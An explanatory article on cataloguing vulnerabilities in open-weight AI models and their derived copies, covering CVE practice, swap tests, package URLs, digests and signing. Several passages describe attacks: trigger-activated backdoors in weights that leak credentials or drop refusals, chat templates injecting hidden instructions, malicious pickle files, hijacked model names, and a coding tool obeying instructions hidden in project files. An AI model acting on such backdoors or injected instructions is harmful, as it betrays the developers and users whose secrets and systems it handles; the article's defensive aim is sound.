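# Cataloguing vulnerabilities and failure modes in open-weight AI models and their derived versions

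## How open-weight models are copied and how software flaws are catalogued

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. People can run the model on their own machines, alter it and publish the altered version under a new name. Others can do the same with that version, so a flaw in the original may turn up in models whose makers don't know about it. Cataloguing these flaws means giving each one a name and keeping a public record of what it affects, the evidence for it and what users should do. Some are vulnerabilities, which let someone break the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Others are failure modes, repeatable ways a model behaves wrongly, with or without an attacker.

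Software security has had a catalogue of flaws since 1999. It is the obvious one to borrow for open-weight models, but it depends on how companies and projects release software, and those conditions mostly stop holding once weights are public. To see why, it helps to know what people copy when they copy a model.

### Weights, and the files around them

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by large tables of weights in successive layers, and produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed until someone alters the file. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has about 27 billion weights, which take up some 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. Nobody can find a flaw by reading these numbers the way a programmer finds a mistake in source code, so someone who suspects a flaw mostly has to run the model and watch what it does.

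Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires. An outsider who finds a flaw in one of these models therefore has the weights but usually cannot trace the flaw to the training examples behind it.

People mostly share models through model hubs, which are sites that host model files for download. The best known is Hugging Face, whose *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. Each model has its own repository, a folder that keeps a history of every change. According to Hugging Face's *Uploading models*, these are ordinary Git repositories, the kind programmers use for code.

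Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for its customers, expects a model repository to contain a configuration file, the weights and the tokeniser's files. The configuration file gives the model's dimensions, such as the number of layers, so that a program can build the right structure to load the weights into. The weights are often split across several files with an index. The tokeniser cuts text into fragments and gives each fragment a number. For a chat model, one of the tokeniser's files should also contain a chat template, a pattern for laying out the instructions, the user's messages and the model's replies as one continuous text, with markers where each begins. Some repositories also hold program code. Thomas (2026), in *Getting a custom PyTorch LLM onto the Hugging Face Hub*, describes how a home-made model must be uploaded with its code before the standard loading software can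 run it.

Any of these files can change what the user sees. Two repositories with identical weights may behave differently because their chat templates differ, so the phrase "the same model" is ambiguous.

### Six ways to make one model from another

Publishing an altered model takes a few lines of code. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* shows students how to load an existing model, optionally train it or add to its tokeniser, and call a function that creates a new repository in their own profile. The original developer is not involved. The result is called a derived model, and the original is its base model.

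The most familiar kind of derived version is the fine-tune, made by training a model further on new data. This may change all the weights slightly, and it produces a complete model of the same size. Fine-tuning can be very cheap. *Public Safety*, part of a report on open weights by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), cites work that removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200.

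An adapter adds a small set of weights to a model without changing the base weights. In the common design, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the maker starts with a table of weights W, which has d rows and k columns, and trains two thin tables, B (d rows by r columns) and A (r by k), where r is small. The program then computes with W + BA in place of W, usually with a scaling factor on BA. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8, W has about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter about 65,000. An adapter is useless without its base model, so *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a set of course notes, recommends that beginners publish the adapter with a note of the exact base model and revision. The alternative is to add BA into W once and publish the sum as an ordinary full-size model, whose file layout doesn't show that an adapter was used.

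Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits. A simple scheme divides the weights into blocks, gives each block a scale s, and replaces each weight w with a whole number q such that w ≈ s·q. Four bits allow sixteen values of q. This shrinks a 27-billion-weight model from 54 gigabytes to around 14, small enough for a good home computer, but the rounding slightly changes nearly every weight, which may change the model's behaviour. Uploaders who follow Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* put quantised versions in a separate repository, so a single model soon has several entries on the hub.

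A merge combines the weights of two or more models that share a layout. The simplest method is a weighted average, αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two full sets of weights and α is a number between 0 and 1. A distilled student is a model trained to imitate the outputs of an existing model, the teacher. It may pick up the teacher's behaviour without containing any of its weights. A re-upload is the same model posted under another account, perhaps in another file format.

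Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a field where uploaders can name the base model, or list several models for a merge. The site then works out whether the upload is a fine-tune, adapter, quantised version or merge. It has no label for re-uploads or for models distilled from another model. The scheme also depends on uploaders filling in the field honestly, which is one reason researchers also try to infer descent from the weights themselves.

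*hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset on the Hugging Face hub, lists 134,553 models declared as derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family, including 94,320 adapters, 28,908 fine-tunes and 9,564 quantised copies. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) put the total at more than 113,000 in March 2026. By December it had passed 170,000, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), an article about the site's autumn report from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网. These totals may not all use the same method, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face estimate of 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026.

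Many people never download the developer's own files. On the hub's list of trending models in late October 2026, DeepSeek's own upload of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 showed 117,000 downloads, while a quantised copy from another account, ISTA-DASLab, showed 1.38 million. Two more copies on the list had "abliterated" or "UNCENSORED" in their names, words that uploaders use for models whose refusals they have tried to remove. Download counts are only a rough guide to the number of users, because for at least some models, as Hugging Face explains, the counter goes up every time a program loads the configuration file, and one user can do that many times. But people also build on copies. In the report that Constellation Research quotes, the third largest account among those whose models other people build on is Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in quantised and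 ready-to-train form, so many derived models are themselves made from copies.

### How a software flaw gets its name

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme began in September 1999. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains it with government money. In April 2025 the contract came within a day of lapsing before it was extended by eleven months. In March 2026 the acting head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that the programme had full funding. Each publicly known vulnerability gets one identifier, made up of the letters CVE, a year and a number of at least four digits. The number always had four digits until January 2015, when the programme changed the format because it expected to need more than 9,999 identifiers a year.

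MITRE issues some identifiers itself, and other organisations issue the rest as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), a title that dates from 2005. Each CNA works within a stated scope. Many are suppliers, such as Microsoft, Oracle and Red Hat, that number the flaws in their own products. A coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center can issue identifiers for products that no other CNA covers. A CNA may reserve an identifier while a flaw is secret. The public entry then shows only that the identifier is taken, and the description follows when the flaw becomes public. If the report turns out to describe no security flaw, or one that already has an identifier, MITRE or the CNA can mark the entry as rejected.

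A shared CVE identifier lets two people tell that they mean the same flaw. Suppose a researcher reports that a malformed picture crashes an image library, while a security company warns its customers about a memory error in the same library. An administrator who reads both can't tell from the descriptions whether she has one problem or two, or whether last week's update fixed either of them. If both reports have the same CVE identifier, she knows they describe one flaw, and her scanning software can match the identifier against a database and look up the fix.

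Identifiers are usually used alongside coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells those who can fix it and gives them time to do so before telling the public. The length of the wait depends on negotiation and custom. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, allows 90 days from the day it notifies the supplier. Disclosure of the chip flaws Meltdown and Spectre took seven months. Some people prefer an older practice, full disclosure, in which the finder publishes without waiting, because they say silence gives users a false sense of security. The argument for waiting is that publishing before a fix exists helps attackers more than users, but this argument is weaker when a fix is unlikely.

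### Supplier, version, replacement

Suppose the flaw in the image library affects versions 2.0 to 2.3. The finder writes to the maintainers, a CNA reserves an identifier, the maintainers release version 2.4, the record goes public with the words "versions before 2.4", and users update. This process depends on three conditions. The library has a supplier who can receive the report. Its versions follow one another, so "before 2.4" identifies a definite set. The fix replaces the faulty version, at least for users who install updates.

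Now let her find a flaw in an open-weight model.

She should still write to the developer of the base model, but the developer is responsible for only one repository. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* quotes the security company Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe as saying that the original developer "cannot control every copy or subsequent modification." The developer is also not always the right party to contact. The same article describes an experiment in which the security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, and in a coding tool this one made the altered model hand over project credentials. Alibaba was not at fault and has nothing to repair in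 its own files. If a criminal had made and posted that copy, the criminal would have been its only supplier. Thousands of hobbyists and small groups also quantise and adapt other people's models. Hugging Face reports that developers with no company or institution behind them accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Some would reply to a report of a flaw, but others have probably forgotten their accounts.

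Versions are hardly easier. Within one repository the history of changes does give an order, and a record could use it. Across repositories there is none. A fine-tune of Qwen3.8-27B is neither earlier nor later than a quantised copy of it, and a merge has two parents that may each have a different flaw. Names help little. One popular entry on Hugging Face's trending list has a name of fifteen parts joined by hyphens, which starts with Qwen3.8-27B, ends with GGUF and has "TURBO", "Heretic" and two unexplained numbers in between. A reader can make out the base model at the front and the file format at the end, but the name gives no clue whether this copy came before or after some other, or whether a flaw in the base survived whatever happened in the middle. No phrase like "before 2.4" will cover it. (Whether a flaw in weights should have a CVE identifier at all is a separate dispute.)

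The assumption about replacement is the one that fails most completely for open-weight models. A company that serves a closed model from its own machines can update it for every user at once, but a developer of open weights can only publish new files alongside the old ones. Anyone who built on the old files would have to download the new ones and redo their own work, because an adapter or fine-tune made from the old weights does not improve when the base model does. Microsoft and NVIDIA, in guidance reported by Help Net Security, warn that retraining and redistributing weights may lag behind new threats. They advise organisations to keep controls around the model that can be updated faster, such as input and output filters.

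People also copy open-source code into their own projects, and old versions of it run for years on machines that nobody updates. Cataloguing of software flaws has continued despite this. But a fix to source code is often a few lines that anyone with a copy can read and apply, and there is no general equivalent for model weights that someone else has since retrained, rounded or averaged with another model's.

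The developer also cannot take the faulty version back. The release of weights "cannot feasibly be reversed", as NTIA puts it, and altered copies are hard to monitor unless someone uploads them publicly. A hub can delete a repository. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it’s too late* mentions that Hugging Face removed a modified version of the model GLM-5.3 in 2026 for breaking the site's content policy. The article is mainly about bloggers who urged people to save their favourite models, including GLM-5.3, to their own disks after the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. Deleting a repository's page stops further downloads from that page but leaves saved copies intact on machines that neither the hub nor the developer can count.

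## Deciding what kind of flaw it is

A flaw can be in a model's weights or in the program that loads them. Updating the program fixes a flaw there, whichever copy of the model a person has. A flaw in the weights is present in every exact copy and may be present in any model made from them. Someone who finds a flaw therefore needs to locate its cause before she can say which models it affects or whom to tell.

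A flaw can be in any of four places. The first is the loading software, which reads the files and does the arithmetic. The second is the model file, which here means everything in the download except the weights (the learned numbers), including the file format, the chat template and any program code in the repository. The third is the weights themselves. The fourth is the application around the model, such as a chat window or a coding tool, with its own instructions, filters and access to other programs.

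### Replacing one part at a time

To decide which kind of flaw it is, the finder reproduces it and then replaces one part, keeping the rest the same. If the flaw disappears with the replacement and returns with the original, that part is at least a necessary cause. She can start with the easiest test, which is usually sending the same prompt to the model without the application. A flaw that occurs while the file is loading is probably in the loader or the file, because the weights do nothing until a program computes with them.

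Some replacements change more than they seem to. People who convert a model to another format often quantise it in the same step, which changes the weights as well as the file. Tests can also miss a flaw by chance, since most programs pick a model's words partly at random. If a flaw appears in a share p of attempts, the chance of missing it in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Five attempts have about a 3% chance of missing a flaw that appears half the time, but even twenty attempts have about a 36% chance of missing one that appears 5% of the time.

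### The loader and the file

PyTorch, a widely used library for running models, usually saves weights in the pickle format, which can run code when someone opens the file. Its weights_only option is supposed to prevent this by loading only the numbers, and PyTorch's documentation described the option as safe. In April 2025, a flaw found by Ji'an Zhou became public. Identified as CVE-2025-32434, it allowed a file to run commands on the user's machine even with the option on. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) lists 38 affected versions, from 1.0.0 to 2.5.1, and gives 2.6.0 as the fix. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail* (2025) shows a severity of 9.3 out of 10, but that score came from GitHub, and the database's own analysts had not yet given one.

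Here the deciding test is to load the same file with version 2.6.0. The attack fails in that version, so the fault was in the loader. The tester has to leave the option on in both runs. With it off, the new version will also run code from a pickle file, because the format works that way, so she would learn nothing about Zhou's flaw.

Loading software often comes in several pieces, and updating one may not fix a flaw in the rest. HiddenLayer's *Security Advisory* describes an October 2025 flaw in Keras, another library, which can load PyTorch components. Keras turned the safe option off, so a user with the newest PyTorch would still have been exposed.

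Pickle files are dangerous in themselves. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle is a list of instructions that the loader carries out in order. Many of these only rebuild stored data, but others import a function and call it with arguments supplied by the file, so whoever made the file can run almost any command on the user's machine. In Hugging Face's demonstration, the loader runs the added code and still returns the expected data. Real cases exist, although some may be tests. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* traces goober2, a model flagged on Hugging Face, to a South Korean research network and suggests that security researchers may have made it.

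The safetensors format removes this danger by leaving out instructions for the loader to run. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, a file has a header of at most 100 megabytes that describes the tables of weights, followed by the raw numbers. PyTorch's *Safetensors* states that loading such a file cannot run arbitrary code. One can therefore test the original file by converting the same weights to safetensors, at the same precision, and loading them again. If the unwanted command no longer runs, the cause was in the original file.

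She should do this on an isolated machine, because a conversion program may have to open the suspect pickle first. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of the safetensors library, found that an attacker could run code through a PyTorch conversion tool. It also found that malformed text could crash part of the library, so a loader can be faulty even when the format is safe.

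Pickle files are still in use. *DITTO* (2026), a study of recently created, popular repositories on Hugging Face, found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of the repositories (9.3%). Hugging Face's scanner had marked 21 of the files as unsafe and 2,998 as needing caution, and the site warns that its scan is not foolproof. The danger persists partly because uploaders who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle file beside it, as *PickleBall* (2025) found, so two people can download "the same model" from one page and only one of them gets the malicious file. Also, PyTorch's safe option does not load 15% of the files on Hugging Face, a figure cited in *SafePickle* (2026), which gives users a reason to turn it off. A file's extension is only a rough guide to whether it contains a pickle. HiddenLayer lists a case in which an attacker could hide one inside HDF5, a different format.

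A hostile chat template can be mistaken for a fault in the weights. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* describes altered templates that add hidden instructions to the prompt when the user's message contains a certain phrase. The model behaves normally on any other message, so its outputs look just like those of a model with a backdoor in its weights. Converting the weights to safetensors may not rule out the template as the cause, since the conversion can carry the template over. The tester has to restore the developer's original template. If the behaviour stops, the template was the cause and the model doesn't need retraining.

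### The weights

ProjectDiscovery's altered copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the one that handed over project credentials, is a clear case of a flaw in the weights. In ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, the model made the malicious call on all 50 test prompts that contained the trigger and behaved correctly on all 50 that did not. The project cost less than $50. ProjectDiscovery sells security products and the test was small, but 50 prompts are enough to show an effect this consistent. The runs without the trigger are weaker evidence, since 50 correct results are still compatible with a misfire rate of up to about 6%. Running Alibaba's original weights with the same coding tool and prompts would test whether the altered weights are responsible. ProjectDiscovery ran a similar comparison with a smaller model of 1.5 billion weights, and the clean control never made the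 malicious call.

In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) carried out a fuller version of the swap on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model of 176 billion weights with a built-in memory. The memory looks up stored values for short runs of text and mixes them into the computation. They changed only the 32.8 million weights that control this mixing, 0.019% of the total, and left the rest as Alibaba had published them. Then they measured how often the original and altered models complied with harmful requests from two standard test sets, with and without a meaningless trigger phrase.

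| Weights and prompt | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original weights, trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered weights, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered weights, trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The original model hardly responds to the trigger, and the altered model looks harmless without it. Someone who tested only ordinary harmful requests would have rated the altered model slightly safer than the original. It also did nearly as well on 100 ordinary factual questions, with 84 right against 87, a gap that could easily be chance. An AI judge scored the harmful answers, which would be a worry, but a human who reviewed the 165 triggered answers disagreed with it on only two. (The two columns come from separately altered copies, so they are two demonstrations rather than one model tested twice.)

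Fogel and colleagues located a backdoor more exactly in a small model of 14.2 million weights, built for the purpose. The backdoor worked on 96.6% of triggered inputs. When they replaced the memory's output around the trigger with the clean model's values, the rate fell to 0.08%. When they put the altered memory's output into the clean model, the backdoor worked there at the same 96.6% rate. Few finders could do this with a large model, and "in the weights" is precise enough for most catalogue entries. But anyone who compares only the main body of a model's weights with the original would miss this attack, because those weights would match.

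Some backdoors are triggered by a context rather than a phrase. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes planting one such backdoor in five models, where the context is built up from many small cues. Whoever finds a backdoor like this can't write the trigger down as a phrase, so they need a set of prompts that share the context and a matching set that don't.

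The swap also requires a clean model. A tester who compares a suspect copy with another doctored copy may see no difference and blame the application. In guidance reported by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend checking cryptographic signatures before studying behaviour, because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is".

If the flaw is in the developer's own release, there is no clean copy to compare it with. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one, and that code for an American defence contractor was 19% more likely to be hackable. A tester can show that the behaviour depends on the customer's name by changing only the name and keeping the weights fixed. She can also try another company's model, but that changes everything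 about the weights. Neither test can show whether someone intended the behaviour or the model picked it up from its training data. Cataloguers can still record the behaviour as a failure mode without deciding which explanation is right.

### The application

The coding tool in ProjectDiscovery's demonstration, OpenAI's Codex CLI, has had a serious flaw of its own. Check Point Research's *OpenAI Codex CLI Command Injection Vulnerability* describes how the tool trusted configuration files inside a project, so anyone who could add a file to the project could run commands on a developer's machine. OpenAI fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-61260, in version 0.23.0, according to TechNadu's *Codex CLI Flaw Allowed Silent Remote Code Execution Through Malicious Repository Configurations*.

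A developer whose credentials were stolen through Codex CLI could have been a victim of either attack. If the theft still works after she switches models, the original model's weights did not cause it. If the theft stops when she updates Codex CLI but keeps the same model, the application was the cause.

Some flaws disappear when any one of several parts is swapped. HiddenLayer reports that Windsurf, another coding tool, could follow instructions hidden in a project's files and send secrets to an outside server without asking the user. Either a model that ignored the hidden instructions or a tool that asked permission would have prevented this. It makes sense to file such a flaw under the part whose owner can stop it most reliably, and to mention the other part in the entry. Here that is the tool, because it can ask permission whichever model it uses.

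### Kinds of flaw and single flaws

CVE-2025-32434 identifies one flaw in one product. Its record also labels the kind of mistake as CWE-502, "Deserialization of Untrusted Data", which means rebuilding program objects from a file that nobody has checked. CWE is the Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's list of kinds of mistakes like this one. An administrator deciding whether to update needs the CVE identifier. The CWE label is more useful to programmers who want to avoid repeating the mistake and to researchers who count how often people make it. Confusing the two makes a catalogue useless, because an entry for "prompt injection in language models" would apply to nearly every product without identifying a specific flaw to fix.

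Four CWE entries are specific to AI. CWE-1427 covers applications that put untrusted text into a model's prompt without neutralising it, which makes prompt injection possible. The Windsurf case fits this entry well. CWE-1426 covers failure to check what a generative model produces. CWE-1434 covers unsafe settings when running a model, such as the amount of randomness in its word choice. The broadest is CWE-1039, which covers recognition systems that fail to detect or handle inputs someone has subtly altered to fool them.

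In version 4.20, released on 30 April 2026, MITRE grouped the four under a new category, number 1446. In *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, MITRE prohibits using that number to label a real vulnerability, because a category is only a heading for browsing. It also asks people to consider whether a flaw is specific to AI at all, and often it isn't. For example, the Codex CLI flaw was in an AI product, but Check Point Research calls it command injection, a type of flaw much older than language models.

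MITRE concedes that it is "still difficult to distinguish common AI/ML related attacks from the underlying weaknesses", and the list reflects this difficulty. Three of the four entries describe mistakes by people who build or run something around a model. The fourth, CWE-1039, is closer to the model itself but concerns inputs that fool a recogniser. None of them describes a backdoor in weights. An older entry, CWE-506, "Embedded Malicious Code", does cover something harmful that somebody planted, but the "code" in BadEngram is 32.8 million altered numbers, with no identifiable faulty line.

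MITRE's other list, ATLAS, avoids the difficulty by cataloguing what attackers do. It groups techniques, such as poisoning training data or tampering with a model before others download it, by the attacker's goal. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* uses it to describe backdoored models in terms of poisoning, evasion and artefact modification. Such descriptions help a company decide what to watch for. But an ATLAS technique doesn't identify the flaw in a particular file, and it is little help when there was no attacker, as when a hobbyist's quantised copy refuses fewer dangerous requests than the original.

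The taxonomy of AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, can classify that copy. It sorts problems by what they affect, under security, ethics and performance, and separately by the stage of development at which they can arise. Bias comes under ethics, while safety and privacy come under performance. The Qwen3-Coder finding fits easily here, though it is awkward to classify under CWE and ATLAS if nobody planted the behaviour. However, an AVID label describes the harm and may not identify the cause. A hostile template and altered weights can produce the same harm but need completely different repairs, so an entry with an AVID label still needs the swap test results.

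### Cases that are hard to place

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its training should make it refuse. The swaps usually trace the flaw to the weights, because the same prompt works in any application that passes it on unfiltered. The prompt is an attack on some weakness in the weights, but nobody can locate that weakness, so nobody knows whether ten successful wordings exploit one weakness or ten. Vulnerability to jailbreaks is also a matter of degree. When Fogel and colleagues wrapped every harmful request in a jailbreak, even the original Qwen model complied with 1.7% of the HarmBench requests. An entry for a jailbreak should therefore describe a set of prompts and give their success rate.

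Whether it is a vulnerability depends on who gets hurt. Someone who talks her own copy of a model into writing a phishing email has seen a failure mode, but she has not broken into anything. If a stranger's message gets an assistant to forward its owner's mail, confidentiality is gone and "vulnerability" is the right word. (The rules for CVE identifiers complicate this further.)

Removed refusals are hard to classify because the publisher may have removed them deliberately and may advertise the change. ProjectDiscovery notes that "abliterated" versions exist of most popular open-weight models, including Qwen, Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Restoring the original weights brings the refusals back, so the altered weights are clearly the cause. But a user who chose the model for this behaviour got what its page promised, and calling it a defect would add thousands of entries to a catalogue without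 warning readers of anything new. The altered model in BadEngram also loses its refusals, but only when the trigger appears, and its users would have no warning. A more useful test is whether the model does what its publisher says it does. By that test, an honestly labelled abliterated model needs a description of its behaviour, while the same weights published under the original model's name need a warning. The test also covers accidental losses, since Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards and leave its performance intact. An honest label about refusals does not rule out other changes to the weights. ProjectDiscovery put abliterated models in its title because they are the most common reason people download altered weights without checking them.

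A model may memorise passages from its training data and repeat them word for word. If those passages include private records, anyone with the weights can try to extract them, which is a loss of confidentiality even though every file is intact and every program works as designed. Reciting a famous speech, by contrast, is not a security flaw. The person who finds a passage often can't tell whether it is a leak, because few developers publish their training data, and a telephone number in a model's answer may be real or invented. For a derived model, swapping in the base model and repeating the test helps. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes an open-weight model on patients' letters and publishes the result. If the clinic's model recites a real letter and the base model never does, the leak almost certainly came from the fine-tuning, and the entry belongs to the clinic's model and any models derived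 from it.

Memorisation can leak a patient's letter, but it can also help an investigator. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026) found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that trained the backdoor into them, and used this to recover such examples from the models. A finder may be able to get the trigger for her swap test this way.

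## Stating exactly which model files are affected

Once the finder has traced a flaw to one part of a model, she has to tell other people which files contain that part. Suppose an invented company, ExampleLab, has posted a model called Example-7B on Hugging Face. Its seven billion weights, stored at two bytes each, are split over three safetensors files and come with a tokeniser and a chat template. The finder discovers that the model reveals its confidential instructions when a message contains a certain phrase, and her swap tests point to the weights. If her report names only "Example-7B", someone who has a quantised copy from another account can't tell whether it concerns him. Someone who has ExampleLab's own files can't tell either if ExampleLab has since replaced them.

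She can give the files' location as a package URL, which is a standard address. She can also give their digests, which are short values computed from their contents. Giving both is best because they fail in different circumstances.

### Package URLs

A package URL, or purl, is a one-line address for a piece of software. Ecma International's *Package-URL (PURL) specification* (2025) divides it into seven parts:

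`scheme:type/namespace/name@version?qualifiers#subpath`

The scheme is always `pkg`. The type is the ecosystem the software belongs to, such as `npm` for JavaScript packages, and it determines what the other parts mean. Every purl needs a scheme, a type and a name, but the rest is optional unless the type requires it. For ExampleLab's release, the purl would be:

`pkg:huggingface/ExampleLab/Example-7B@5d0c7e21a94b3f68c2e17a0b95d4836fe1c2a7b9`

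Here the namespace is the account and the name is the repository. The version is a Git commit hash, which Git computes from a snapshot of the repository's contents and the history before it. If ExampleLab changes a single file, the next commit has a different hash. Hugging Face stores large files outside Git, but Git records each one's digest, so the hash covers the weights too. Qualifiers add details such as the address of another server, and a subpath points to one file or folder inside the repository.

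Ecma International, a standards body, adopted purl as ECMA-427 in December 2025. The standard covers the syntax and how to define a type, but contains no types. The Package URL project, which is behind the scheme, maintains a separate list that includes the rules for Hugging Face. Purl is also on its way to becoming an ISO standard, according to the project, and most software vulnerability databases already use it.

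CVE records have had a field for purls since 29 October 2025, when the CVE Program (2025) updated its record format to version 5.2.0. The field, `packageURL`, is in the list of affected products and apparently takes purls without versions. While the change was still a proposal, Andrew Lilley Brinker of MITRE amended it to exclude versions from these purls. CVE records store versions separately, so this avoids recording the same fact twice. For a model, though, it puts the repository in one field and the commit hash in another. A program that copies only the purl gets an address that covers everything ExampleLab ever posts in that repository.

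Minutes of the CVE Board describe a proposal to add two fields to the CVE format, one for purls and one for OmniBOR Artifact IDs, which a program computes from the bytes of a file. Of the two, the CVE Program's release notes for version 5.2.0 list only purls. The same release stopped people from adding new properties to the entries for affected products, so an organisation that issues CVE identifiers can't create a digest field there. It can put a digest in the written description, but scanning software is unlikely to look for it in that text.

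### When the same name leads to different files

Most people download a model without specifying a commit hash. The usual loading code takes an account and a model name and fetches the latest version, which on Hugging Face is whatever the `main` branch contains that day. Suppose the finder tests Example-7B in March, ExampleLab changes the chat template in April, and she publishes her report in May. If the report gives only the model's name, readers will download a chat template she never tested. Including the commit hash prevents this, but Ecma International defines a version as "a plain and opaque string", so a reader has to check the repository's history to learn which of two hashes came first.

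A commit also covers every file in the repository. If ExampleLab had left a pickle copy of the weights beside the safetensors files, and only the pickle file ran a hidden command, the same purl would cover the dangerous file and the harmless ones. The Hugging Face type has no qualifier for the file format. Adding a subpath such as `#pytorch_model.bin` narrows the purl to one file, which is enough to identify a single malicious pickle. The finder would need three purls to list weights split over three files.

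When someone deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name and upload a different model at the old address (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025, *Model Namespace Reuse*). The two researchers, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for models that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered after the original account had been deleted. For each platform, they registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own server. When they deployed the models, both platforms ran the code, which gave the researchers access to the environment where the model was running. They also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to names an attacker could claim.

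Deleting an account usually makes downloads fail for a while, which gives users some chance of noticing. There may be no warning if the owner transferred the model first. Suppose another company buys ExampleLab, moves Example-7B to its own account and later deletes the ExampleLab account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so existing code keeps working. If an attacker then registers "ExampleLab" and uploads a model called Example-7B, the redirect stops and the same code fetches the attacker's model. Google has scanned for abandoned models every day since Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, and it blocks the deployment of any it finds. But the researchers still considered the risk open when they published that September.

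They advise developers to fix the commit hash in their code. The attacker's repository won't contain that commit, so the download will fail instead of delivering his model. If he copied the original history to include the commit, developers would get the original files. A catalogue entry also needs the hash. After a takeover, a name alone would point to the attacker's files, and if his model didn't have the flaw, people who tested it might conclude that the originals were safe.

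Copies on other sites have purls of their own. Saraf and Balassiano note that Kaggle, a site for data scientists, offers thousands of models that came from Hugging Face, and people who download them there may never see the original page. A copy of Example-7B in Azure's or Databricks' model store would use the type `mlflow`, with a plain version number such as 3. A copy in a registry built for software containers would use `oci`, whose version is a digest of the stored package. A copy on a site with no type of its own would use `generic`, which can include a checksum. All of these purls could refer to the same weights, but a program that compared them as text would find no match. A model's name can also omit its ancestry. *Models Don't Have Passports*, a paper from Cisco, gives the example of NVIDIA's Nemotron family, which includes some releases derived from Qwen weights, and tests whether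 one can detect such ancestry from the weights themselves.

### Digests, for whole files and for tables of weights

SHA-256, the usual way to compute a digest, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. If a reader's weight file has the digest given in the finder's report, it is the file the finder tested, wherever it came from. Readers can check this on their own machines, even if the original page has disappeared.

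If the digests differ, he learns much less. A safetensors header has room for notes, and adding one word to them changes the digest while all seven billion weights stay the same. Joining ExampleLab's three files into one, or converting them to another format at the same precision, also changes the digests but not the weights. The model would still reveal its instructions, but the digests of its weight files would no longer match any in the report. So although a matching digest is good evidence that a file is affected, a different one should never be taken to mean that the file is unaffected, especially since an attacker can get past a list of bad digests by changing one byte.

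Some of these problems would go away if programs computed digests for the tables of weights and not just for the files. Programmers call such a table a tensor, and a model the size of Example-7B typically has a few hundred. For each tensor i, a program would compute

hᵢ = H(nameᵢ, shapeᵢ, number formatᵢ, valuesᵢ)

where H is SHA-256. It could then sort the results by tensor name and combine them into one digest for all the weights, W = H(h₁, h₂, …, hₙ). How the weights are split between files makes no difference to W. A conversion from pickle to safetensors leaves it the same too, as long as the conversion keeps the names and the precision.

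A separate digest for each tensor would also help investigators locate a change. The BadEngram attack changed only a tiny share of a model's weights. A file digest would show that some very large file was different, but that is also true of a harmless copy with an edited header. Digests per tensor would show which tables had changed and confirm that the others matched the original model's.

But this method also fails whenever the numbers change even slightly, as they do in quantisation and full fine-tuning. Even switching between two 16-bit number formats changes the stored bytes. Some conversions keep the values but rename the tensors or reorder their rows. The converter for llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on home computers, does both with some models. Cataloguers could deal with renaming by agreeing on standard names, but someone could still break every match by deliberately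 changing one weight in each tensor by a tiny amount, which would probably leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

### Signatures and bills of materials

A digest is only as trustworthy as the place where the reader found it. Someone who breaks into ExampleLab's account can replace both the model and the digest printed beside it. To guard against this, ExampleLab could list every file in its release with its digest and sign the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key could then recompute the digests and check the signature. The Model Signing project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) provides software that does this for a whole model at once. Signers can use an ordinary key or Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to an account such as an email address. NVIDIA signs the models in its NIM packages so that customers can detect changes before running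 a model. *Signing ML Artifacts*, a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, presents signing as a way to establish trust between model makers and users.

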